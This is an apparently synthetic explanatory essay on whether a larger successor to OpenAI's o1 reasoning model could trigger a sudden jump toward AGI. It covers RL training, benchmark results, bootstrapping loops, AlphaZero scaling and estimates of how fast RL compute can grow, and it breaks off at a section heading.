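# Could a scaled-up successor to o1 bring a sudden jump toward AGI?

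## What o1 was and what a jump toward AGI would mean

OpenAI o1 is a large language model that OpenAI introduced in September 2024. It was the first widely known reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in a long written chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. o1's scores rose as OpenAI used more computation for that training, and again when the finished model used more computation on each answer. This raised the question of whether successors with far more computation would improve steadily or leap toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work.

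### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, developers have it predict the next token, a word or piece of one, throughout a very large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly and has absorbed a good deal of knowledge. For years, labs improved their models mainly by scaling up this stage. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the growth of pre-training stalled, and that since late 2024 developers have instead scaled up a second stage, reinforcement learning (RL).

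OpenAI has disclosed little about how it ran the second stage for o1. Its launch page, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), mentions a large-scale RL algorithm that works on the chain of thought and uses data efficiently. *OpenAI o1 results*, an analysis by ARC Prize, a group that runs reasoning tests, infers that OpenAI could generate large numbers of artificial chains of thought and train on them. For details, one has to turn to a Chinese lab that built a similar model and published its method.

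DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes an experimental model called R1-Zero. The lab took a base model and gave it verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose answers a computer can check: mathematics problems with a definite result, or programming problems that come with tests. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple set of rules gave an attempt one reward for a correct final answer and another for laying out reasoning and answer in the required format. Nothing graded the reasoning itself. The algorithm then scored each attempt against its group:

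advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and count only the reward for correctness, which is 1 or 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, no attempt scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally for RL to improve it.

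DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps of this with 32 questions in each, for a total of more than five million attempts. It measured progress with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 15 questions and numerical answers. Accuracy on the 2024 contest, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. When the model checks a step, finds an error and starts again, it reaches the right result more often than when it sticks with its first idea, so training reinforces checking, which makes the answers longer. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became common in R1-Zero's reasoning, usually where the model returned to an earlier step. *o1 a technical primer*, an early explainer, calls the equivalent process in o1 "implicit search", meaning that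 the model tries different approaches within a single running text, without a separate search program.

Length by itself does not seem to help, so RL has to find a useful way to use the longer responses. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports an experiment that rewarded small models directly for longer responses. The responses grew substantially, but accuracy stayed about the same.

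### The launch results

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model of May 2024, and with o1-preview, the early version it released in ChatGPT on launch day. The table gives its figures. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Codeforces is a programming contest site that gives contestants a chess-style rating, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects.

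| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| MMLU, one attempt | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

These gains are large, but OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting for computation per answer, so the columns do not compare the models with equal computation. The gains are also uneven. On GPQA Diamond, o1 outscored the PhD experts OpenAI had recruited, but on MMLU, where GPT-4o had already scored 88%, it gained less than three points and scored below o1-preview. Human raters comparing answers to open-ended prompts preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not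 for some ordinary writing tasks. Roughly speaking, the model improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

### Reading the two charts

The launch page also carried two scatter plots, and much of the later argument about o1 goes back to them. Both show o1's accuracy on the AIME with one attempt per problem. One plots it against RL compute, the computation OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and the other against inference compute, the computation the trained model uses to answer. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, describes the difference as training the AI in more effective reasoning techniques versus allowing it to think for longer. In both plots, the dots rise steadily from left to right.

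Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so steps of equal width multiply the value by the same amount (1, 10, 100, 1,000) instead of adding the same amount, as on an ordinary axis (1, 2, 3, 4). In this example, each step is an increase ten times as large as the one before.

Suppose a model scores 20% when it uses $1 of computation per problem, 35% at $10, 50% at $100 and 65% at $1,000. On a chart with a logarithmic cost axis, these four results form a straight line, so the improvement looks steady even though the first 15-point gain costs an extra $9 per problem and the last costs an extra $900. On an ordinary axis, the same results would rise steeply and then flatten almost completely.

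People can reasonably draw opposite lessons from a line like that. If budgets grow tenfold every year, the hypothetical model gains 15 points a year for as long as the money and chips last, but if budgets stay flat, progress from this source nearly stops. The steepness of the line matters too, and *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that the line for RL compute is only half as steep as the one for inference compute.

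OpenAI wrote in the caption that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute, and neither plot shows a sudden rise in accuracy. Both plots also cover a single contest, the AIME, on which no model can score above 100%. Expecting a sudden leap from a larger o1 therefore requires a further argument, either about what happens with more compute than the plots cover or about abilities the AIME does not measure. One possible basis for such an argument is OpenAI's statement on the launch page that the limits on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pre-training, and that it was still investigating them.

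### The successors, and three ways to be larger

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The system card for the full o1, which describes the model and its risks, is dated 5 December (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI announced o3 later that month (there was no o2). The smaller o3-mini came first, with a system card dated 31 January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), and o3 followed in April. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and combined quick answers and long reasoning in one product.

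By early September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models of late 2026. But public releases lag behind the models labs have internally. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of two technology executives' statements that AGI had arrived. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proposed proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it.

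"A larger o1" can mean several things, the most literal being more RL on the same base model. The jump from o1 to o3 seems to have been largely of this sort. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, reports in *How far can reasoning models scale* that a chart in OpenAI's o3 announcement showed o3 with ten times o1's training compute. Epoch AI thinks the chart showed RL compute rather than the total, because the earliest version of o1 on it had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on the AIME, which would be unlikely for a model whose entire training had been that small.

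A successor could also have a larger base model with more pre-training. A stronger base model succeeds more often on hard questions, so RL has more correct attempts to reinforce. This route was largely untried when o1 appeared. In January 2025, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* noted that there were still no released models much larger than GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

Developers can also leave the trained model as it is and use more inference compute, through longer chains of thought or more attempts. On the AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring function picked among 1,000. The effect was larger at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points under the normal limit of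 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

One source of improvement can be mistaken for another. Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped at that point. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve might have credited the jump to a breakthrough in reinforcement learning rather than to the higher limit. Commercial releases usually change several things at once, and labs seldom publish how much each change contributed.

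### Three senses of "jump"

A trend break is a score well above what the earlier trend predicts for a model's date. o1's AIME result may be one, because OpenAI's best single-attempt score rose from 9.3% to 74.4% in the four months after GPT-4o. Whether a break appears depends on the test, though, since GPT-4o and o1 are 2.8 points apart on MMLU.

A model has a new kind of ability when it can do a class of task that earlier models could not do at any practical cost. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. It is hard to imagine o1 producing that proof in any affordable number of attempts. Such an ability can appear without a break in the trend, because a steadily improving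 line of models will eventually reach the level a given task requires.

In self-sustaining acceleration, AI speeds up its own development enough that progress keeps getting faster. If one model takes twelve months to develop, and each model's help halves the time needed for the next, the whole infinite series takes two years. If a model instead lets its makers work twice as fast, but later models add no further speedup, new models arrive every six months. That may well show up as a trend break, but the pace then stays constant. In his work on the mathematics of this feedback loop, Ord says that under certain conditions it might produce an "intelligence explosion", with capabilities escalating rapidly.

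Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another. For example, an exam score far above trend is little evidence that a model can run a research programme, which is the ability that a forecast of runaway progress depends on.

### What would count as AGI

AGI is no better defined than the jump toward it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy and better-than-human results, but only across most paid work, so a system could meet it without ever composing anything of note. OpenAI now uses the term less. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles the company published that year shift from a future AGI toward present concerns.

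Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a much stricter definition. In an interview with Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". That includes inventing a theory of physics as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, and he would add physical skill. By that standard, proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough to show that a system is AGI, because he considers coming up with a breakthrough conjecture much harder than solving one. As a test, Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

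Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, prefers to define AGI on a scale. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence exceeds that. Legg would test for minimal AGI with a broad suite of ordinary human tasks. If the system passed, teams of people with full access to its workings would spend months looking for weak points. *A Definition of AGI*, by a large group of academics, sets a similar bar, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and breaks it down using a psychological theory of human abilities.

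How far a successor to o1 would have to jump depends on the definition of AGI. Legg expects several years between minimal and full AGI, so a model could suddenly reach minimal AGI and still be far from what Hassabis means by the term. A model that excels at mathematics but cannot do a routine office job would meet none of these definitions.

The disagreement became public in September 2026. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". As AGI Society pointed out, neither man defined AGI or offered a test for it. No generally accepted test exists. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg thought the announcement premature. The institute, which Legg and Hassabis help to direct, holds that today's systems still fail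 at some basic tasks but expects those gaps to close soon.

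## The case for a threshold that a larger successor would cross

OpenAI's two charts showed o1's accuracy rising smoothly, so people who expected a sudden leap from a larger o1 needed another reason to expect it. The best-developed reason is a feedback loop in which each reasoning model produces training material for the next. If that loop works and one of the next few models can also do AI research, AGI may have been only one or two scale-ups of o1 away. Different people argued for different parts of this case, but few argued for all of it, and the person who described the loop most clearly did not believe the conclusion.

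### The bootstrapping loop

The description came in a reply to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post of January 2025. The post treated the cost of long reasoning as a brake. At its highest setting o3 cost about $3,000 for a single visual puzzle, so the first AGIs might cost too much to run in large numbers. AGI was perhaps a year closer, the post concluded, if the date had moved at all. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, answered that much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for its successor. The loop runs like this:

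1. The current model works on a hard problem for a long time, trying one approach after another, until it reaches a correct answer.
2. The lab cuts out the dead ends and keeps a short, clean solution.
3. The lab trains the next model on many such solutions, so that this model tends to take a good path from the start.
4. The new model searches from a better starting point and solves problems the old one could not. Those solutions become the next batch of training data.

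Suppose o1 needs 100,000 tokens to find a solution that takes 2,000 tokens to write down. A successor that has learned to write the short version directly can spend the other 98,000 on something harder. Gwern also cited Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, who often said that even a fairly short search can let a model match another that is hundreds or thousands of times larger. A lab that trains on the results of search is therefore, in effect, getting data from a model it cannot yet build.

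In this scenario, the $3,000 answers are an investment, and a lab has little reason to sell them. It uses its data centres mostly for search and releases only smaller, cheaper models trained on the large model's output. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that OpenAI was using o1 to generate training data for its next large language model.

Gwern offered all this as a guess at why OpenAI staff had become so optimistic. They might believe that they had "crossed the last threshold of criticality", and that o4 or o5 would automate AI research and do the remaining work. The evidence that they believed this was thin: public remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, jokes on social media and some private conversations. Another participant pointed out that the owners of several of the most excited accounts had given no proof that they worked at OpenAI.

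Gwern did not share the belief, and added to the comment that OpenAI had not achieved AGI and was not about to. The addition ends, "I am trying to figure out what they think." In it, Gwern also warned that o1-style training might be "one weird trick" that raises benchmark scores once, after which normal scaling resumes, and that only "real far transfer", meaning skill that carries over from the training tasks to very different ones, would rule that out. In a later reply, Gwern doubted that a model brilliant at programming would be any good at booking plane tickets, and expected the o1 approach to level off. Another commenter thought OpenAI was probably wrong about how far its curves would generalise, but that complete mastery of mathematics and coding would still matter enormously for AI progress.

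The second step of the loop may be harder than it looks. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from whole attempts, including detours, and one reply to Gwern noted that models often learn badly from reasoning that someone has rearranged or shortened. Gwern suggested leaving the transcripts messy at first. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, also requiring tidy reasoning could leave no successes at all. Once the model succeeds regularly, the lab can gradually start to reward shorter and cleaner solutions.

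### The board-game evidence

There is a working example of such a loop. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from nothing but the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how. A neural network takes in a board position and gives a probability for each legal move, *p*, and a prediction of the result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move the program simulates many continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly. This search yields a second set of move probabilities, *π*. When the game ends, the rules supply the actual result, *z*. Training then adjusts the network to make the following quantity as small as possible:

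loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large network weights

The term (z − v)² shrinks as the predicted result approaches the real one. The sum over possible moves brings the network's first guess closer to the search's output. If the network gives a move a 10% probability and the search raises it to 60%, training pushes the network's guess toward 60%, and the next search starts from that improved guess. With steps of reasoning in place of moves, this is roughly the loop that Gwern described.

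The division of labour also matches, since DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, after four hours, and it lost none of the 100 games of their match. It could do this while examining 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, because the network directed its search to the most promising lines.

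Search still contributed a great deal. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown recalled that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than top human players when it had to move instantly.

Jones (2021) measured how much search is worth compared with training in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained AlphaZero programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, on boards of different sizes. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could reach the same strength with about 15 times less compute during play. A program that needs 3,375 units of search per move would need 225 after ten times as much training, 15 after a hundred times as much, and one after a thousand times as much. A lab pays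 for training once but pays for search every time it uses the model, so search is more economical for a few very valuable answers and training for millions of ordinary ones. In a bootstrapping loop, the lab pays for both, because the answers it gets from search go into the next round of training.

The exchange has a limit. As any one Hex program searches more, its strength follows an S-shaped curve, climbing and then levelling off. This is probably because the computation grows so quickly with depth. In a game with 30 legal moves in each position, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times the computation, and four moves further takes 810,000 times. More search soon adds very little strength unless a better network narrows down the lines worth examining. Gwern remarked that if search alone were enough, computers would have mastered chess in the 1960s. A better network starts a new and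 higher S-curve, so the method has to alternate between search and training.

Jones found no spikes that would point to a threshold. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises the result: playing strength rose with the logarithm of training compute, with the same coefficient on every board size. Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. AlphaZero's rise looks sudden when plotted against time because DeepMind had enough chips to take it through the whole human range in hours. A larger o1 could likewise produce a trend break without any kink in its scaling curve, if its makers multiplied its compute fast enough. It might even gain a new kind of ability that way. But AlphaZero is not a precedent for self-sustaining acceleration, because it improved at chess and did nothing to improve its own algorithm or chips.

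### Days of thinking and "the last hard barriers"

On launch day, Brown said that o1 thought for seconds, but that OpenAI aimed for versions that would "think for hours, days, even weeks" (quoted in Thompson, 2024, *o1*). Their answers would cost more, but Brown asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug, breakthrough batteries or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Brown roughly estimates the room this leaves at eight orders of magnitude, because a typical query costs about a cent while solving some problems is worth millions of dollars. At the Hex exchange rate, a hundred-million-fold increase in search would be worth about a six-million-fold increase in training, which no lab could buy. But the Hex programs levelled off, and a language model that does the same would stop improving long before it used up that budget. Brown conceded in the Sequoia Capital interview that thinking for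 longer has diminishing returns.

Long thinking slows research as well. By mid-2025 OpenAI had an experimental model that reasoned for around 100 minutes at a time and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school students. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown pointed out that when a model thinks for a month, testing it takes a month. Bootstrapping has the same limit, because if each training example takes a month of search, the lab can make many at once but cannot finish a round in less than a month.

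A technical explainer of o1 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, made the broader claim that o1 had removed one of the last hard barriers to AGI. Its argument rests on the "bitter lesson", a maxim in AI research that general methods that exploit more computation outperform others in the long run. The two such methods are learning and search. Language models already had learning, and o1's long chains of thought added a general form of search. The explainer also speculated that AI might already be past the point of sustained self-improvement.

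Search was plausibly missing before o1, and o1's results support that. But the argument gives hardly any reason to accept the separate claim that little else was missing. The conclusion depends on what was still missing after o1, and the argument only covers what o1 added.

### Whether a competent engineer is enough

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these debates, argued that a model could avoid that difficulty if it can improve AI without having every human ability, since the missing abilities can come later. Evolution produced human minds without understanding them, and parents do not need to study AI to have an intelligent child. On his view, recent AI progress has come largely from scaling up simple designs and testing changes to them. He therefore thought an AI would need to be only a competent engineer to build superintelligence, and would not need to match Alexander Grothendieck,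 the mathematician he used as the standard for conceptual invention.

Nesov argued that before o1, nobody could be sure that scaling would give models deliberate step-by-step reasoning. Now that o1 had settled this, he thought the next training systems, with 400 and then 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, might be enough to produce an engineer of this kind. The engineer would run experiments, keep the designs that worked, and eventually find ones with the abilities it lacked.

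This lowers the bar considerably, and it makes the dispute over definitions of AGI less important, since acceleration could begin before any of them applies. Whether the bar is low enough depends on how hard AI research is. One critic called it among the hardest things people do, and expected AI to automate most ordinary software work first. Another participant replied that it is surprisingly easy by the standards of frontier science, because most things work on the first try and the rest is engineering. Nesov's engineer can find the ideas behind the next advances if trial and error is enough, but it may stall if some of them need new concepts. Nesov was unsure whether scaling would directly produce conceptual thought.

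A model that improves itself may also run out of improvements. Suppose the first round of automated engineering halves the cost of training a model of given ability, the second cuts the remaining cost by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on. Every round lowers the cost, but it never falls below about 29% of the original. Acceleration sustains itself only if each round makes the next one easier by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Nesov called this kind of reasoning exploratory engineering, which explores what could happen more than it forecasts what will. Measurements of how much AI research is actually done by models came later.

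### The missing checker

The most persistent objection in the replies to Gwern was about feedback. The rules of Go determine who won each game, so AlphaZero always had a clear result to learn from. Most work has no such rules. When a model summarises a book or writes a proof in ordinary English, something has to decide which attempts go into the training data. If another model decides, it is hard to see how training could produce a model that goes beyond what the judge knows. If people decide, they have to keep setting and grading harder problems, and the model stops improving at about the point where they stop.

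A nearly reliable checker does not solve this. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every correct solution but also 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts one correct solution and about ten wrong ones, so only 9% of the new training data is right. On a problem that the model solves once in 100,000 attempts, the share falls to 0.1%. Harder problems therefore need a better checker, and a bootstrapping loop is designed to move toward harder problems. Go avoids this difficulty because its checker makes no errors at any level of play.

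One of the defenders' answers came from Brown, who said that many problems have solutions that are easier to recognise than to produce. A Sudoku puzzle can take hours to solve and seconds to check, whereas someone who does not know the capital of Bhutan cannot tell whether a proposed answer is right. Brown suggested in the Sequoia Capital interview that this gap helps explain why o1 was so good at science and mathematics. His point is sound for those subjects, but it also implies that the method will work less well where checking an answer is almost as hard as finding one.

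Other people proposed building checkers for tasks that lack them. A lab could score a summary of a book by how well a model can reconstruct the book from it, or have models write simulators of physical systems and compare the predictions with measurements. It could also train a second model to judge individual steps, working backwards from problems with known solutions. The objector replied that this last approach is still circular because the judgment comes from a model.

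Another answer was to train on tasks that computers can check and rely on the skill to spread to other fields. Ilge Akkaya, one of Brown's colleagues on o1, told Sequoia Capital that she had watched the model hit an obstacle in mathematics, back up and try something else. She said this gave her hope that the habit would generalise, but that she did not know whether it would. Hunter Lightman, also on the team, observed that o1 was already better than he was at mathematics but still worse at software engineering. One would not expect that gap if skill spread freely between fields.

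In 2025, OpenAI's IMO team produced newer evidence against the view that RL needs a mechanical check on every answer. Its model wrote proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker. Alex Wei told Sequoia Capital that progress on hard-to-verify tasks had made the team take the method seriously. Three former IMO medallists graded each contest proof and agreed every time. The team did not explain how it had rewarded proofs during training, so outsiders cannot tell how widely the technique applies. Olympiad proofs are also an unusually favourable case, because experts agree on whether they are right.

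### Riemann as a test of the argument

One critic objected that if the Riemann hypothesis is about a thousand times harder than anything people can write training problems for, a model trained this way will never prove it, however much compute a lab adds. Someone else in the discussion expected models to translate ordinary proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two months later he tried this with Gemini 2.5 on one difficult integral, gave up, and admitted he had underestimated the task. He still thought someone would solve the translation problem within a year or two.

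Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026. Few people, even at OpenAI, had expected this so soon. In 2025 Wei had told Sequoia Capital that the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, were "still very far away". The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025), thought an AI proof of the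 Riemann hypothesis was obviously not on the horizon, and named unclear rewards among the obstacles.

The Riemann proof refutes the critic's "never", at least if Claude's training belongs to the family that o1 began, and it fulfils one of Brown's three hopes. It is weaker evidence for a threshold, because it came more than two years and several model generations after o1, and a person took part in the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. As recently as August, an unreleased version of Claude had attempted the hypothesis and failed, though it improved a longstanding related bound, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The change from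 failure to success within about three months looks abrupt, but the human guidance makes it hard to tell how much of that change was due to the model.

Mathematics is also where the loop should do best, because Lean can check proofs automatically, much as the rules of Go determine who won. But as Gwern had noted, Lean can verify that a theorem is true, not that it is important. Outside mathematics, testing can be much slower. A cancer drug needs trials in patients, which take years and which no lab can run a million times.

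### Predictions that later evidence could check

The position implied that each new model would match its predecessor's expensive results at a fraction of the cost, and that labs would keep their strongest models to themselves. Neither prediction does much to test the position, because both would also come true under steady progress, as engineers find efficiencies and public releases lag behind internal work.

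Three other predictions are more informative. Gains should spread from mathematics and coding to tasks without a checker, such as ordinary writing, where human raters saw no advantage for o1-preview over GPT-4o. The models one or two generations after o3 should be able to carry out AI research largely by themselves, as Gwern believed OpenAI staff expected of o4 or o5. And if AI-driven research speeds up further AI research, capability should rise faster each year, even after accounting for the growth in compute. In Hex, by contrast, each tenfold increase in training compute produced about the same gain in strength.

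## The case for fast but steady gains while compute lasts

Growth in reinforcement learning (RL) compute could explain the quick improvement from o1 to o3 without a threshold. OpenAI had probably spent little on RL for o1 compared with the cost of large pre-training runs, so it could afford to increase that spending tenfold, and perhaps tenfold again. On this view, reasoning models improve quickly while RL compute catches up with the rest of the training budget, then slow to a pace that the whole budget can sustain.

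### The crossover point

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released R1, the reasoning model that followed the experimental R1-Zero, and many people wondered how DeepSeek had matched o1 so cheaply.

Amodei's answer starts from ordinary AI scaling, in which each tenfold increase in training cost brings a similar gain. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less. If an improvement doubles efficiency, a lab can train the equivalent of a $10 million model for $5 million. Amodei guessed that such improvements together raised efficiency about fourfold a year.

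Occasionally, labs also find something new to scale, as they did in 2024 with RL on chains of thought. Every company was still spending so little on this second stage of training that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei called this a "crossover point", when a powerful method is still early on its scaling curve. For a short time, any company with a strong base model could afford to make a good reasoning model. He expected that to end as companies raised their RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

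Even if every tenfold increase in spending improves the model equally, a lab can go from $0.1 million to $1 million in weeks but may need years to prepare for the step from $100 million to $1 billion. Gains would then slow because of the budget, even though the method works as well as before.

Benjamin Todd, who writes introductions to AI forecasting, estimated that R1's RL stage had probably cost about $1 million and that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could afford to spend $1 billion on the same process, a thousand times as much. Better chips and algorithms would let them do more training for the same money. But a larger base model needs more computation for every token it generates, so a lab that also used a larger model would get fewer attempts for the same money.

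Steady gains can still be fast, so someone can reject the idea of a threshold and still expect AGI within a few years. Amodei himself thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

### How far RL had to go

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI tried to measure how much room remained to scale compute. He started from the tenfold increase between o1 and o3 on OpenAI's chart, which he took to mean RL compute. A rough calculation shows that the chart is unlikely to mean total compute.

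The chart's axis probably shows RL compute rather than total compute. Suppose it showed total compute, and o3 used 10²⁶ FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation), about as much as the largest training runs of the time. The earliest o1 on the chart, with a ten-thousandth of that, would have used 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 300 times more, so it is hard to believe that this o1 could have scored 25% on the AIME when GPT-4o scored only 9.3%. OpenAI would also have had to train a series of o1 models with pre-training cut short, just to fill in the chart. If the axis shows RL compute, the points can be the same model at successive stages of RL.

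The chart gives only a ratio, so You used R1 as a stand-in for o1 because the two had similar benchmark scores. His colleague Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, and that the model wrote around 2 trillion tokens during that stage. The comparison is loose because o1 is probably a larger model than R1, since it costs more to run, and because outsiders do not know which lab's training was more efficient.

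Other published figures are much lower. The RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took around 10²³ FLOP, and that of Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning took less than 10²⁰. But Nvidia had first trained its model on reasoning generated by R1, and Microsoft had first trained its model on reasoning generated by o3-mini. These figures are therefore better evidence of how much compute it takes to imitate a reasoning model than of how much it takes to build the best one.

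The largest training runs had by then passed 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset above that level. R1's RL stage was therefore about 170 times smaller than the largest runs. If o1's RL stage was the same size as R1's, then o3's was about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the gap had already shrunk to a factor of about 17. In You's view, both OpenAI models were probably still below the frontier, though not by many factors of ten, but he did not commit to a figure for either.

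### When the two budgets meet

While the RL stage is small, multiplying it barely raises total training compute. If a model uses 99 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for RL, ten times as much RL raises the total from 100 units to 109. The next tenfold increase in RL brings the total to 199, and the one after that to 1,099, more than five times the previous total. From then on, a lab can scale RL only about as fast as it can scale total training compute.

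The time this takes depends on the starting gap and the two growth rates. You's estimates were that RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months and that the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. With the middle value of four months:

months until RL catches up = log₁₀(gap) ÷ (1/4 − log₁₀(4)/12)

RL compute grows by 0.25 orders of magnitude a month and the frontier by about 0.05, so RL gains about 0.2 orders of magnitude on the frontier each month. A hundredfold gap is two orders of magnitude, so RL closes it in about ten months. In that time, RL compute grows about 316-fold and the frontier about 3.2-fold. The table shows how many months this takes for other gaps and other rates of RL growth.

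| Starting gap | RL tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 100 times | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 1,000 times | 11 | 15 | 20 |

A tenfold error in the gap moves the date by only about five months in the middle column. This is why Josh You could expect the growth of RL compute to slow within a year or so despite knowing little about o1 and o3.

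Once RL compute catches up with the frontier, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four. If RL starts 100 times below the frontier, Todd's thousandfold increase would take roughly 20 months, with ten for the first 316-fold and another ten for the remaining factor of about three.

This calculation covers only raw compute. If better methods also make RL four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed for training in general, then a fourfold yearly increase in compute has the effect of a sixteenfold one, and each tenfold increase in effective compute takes about ten months. Josh You noted that most of the progress in reasoning models so far might have come from better data and algorithms. If so, models could keep improving quickly after growth in compute slowed. The calculation therefore gives good reason to expect growth in RL compute to slow, but much weaker reason to expect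 the models' progress to slow with it.

### What the models of 2025 and 2026 used

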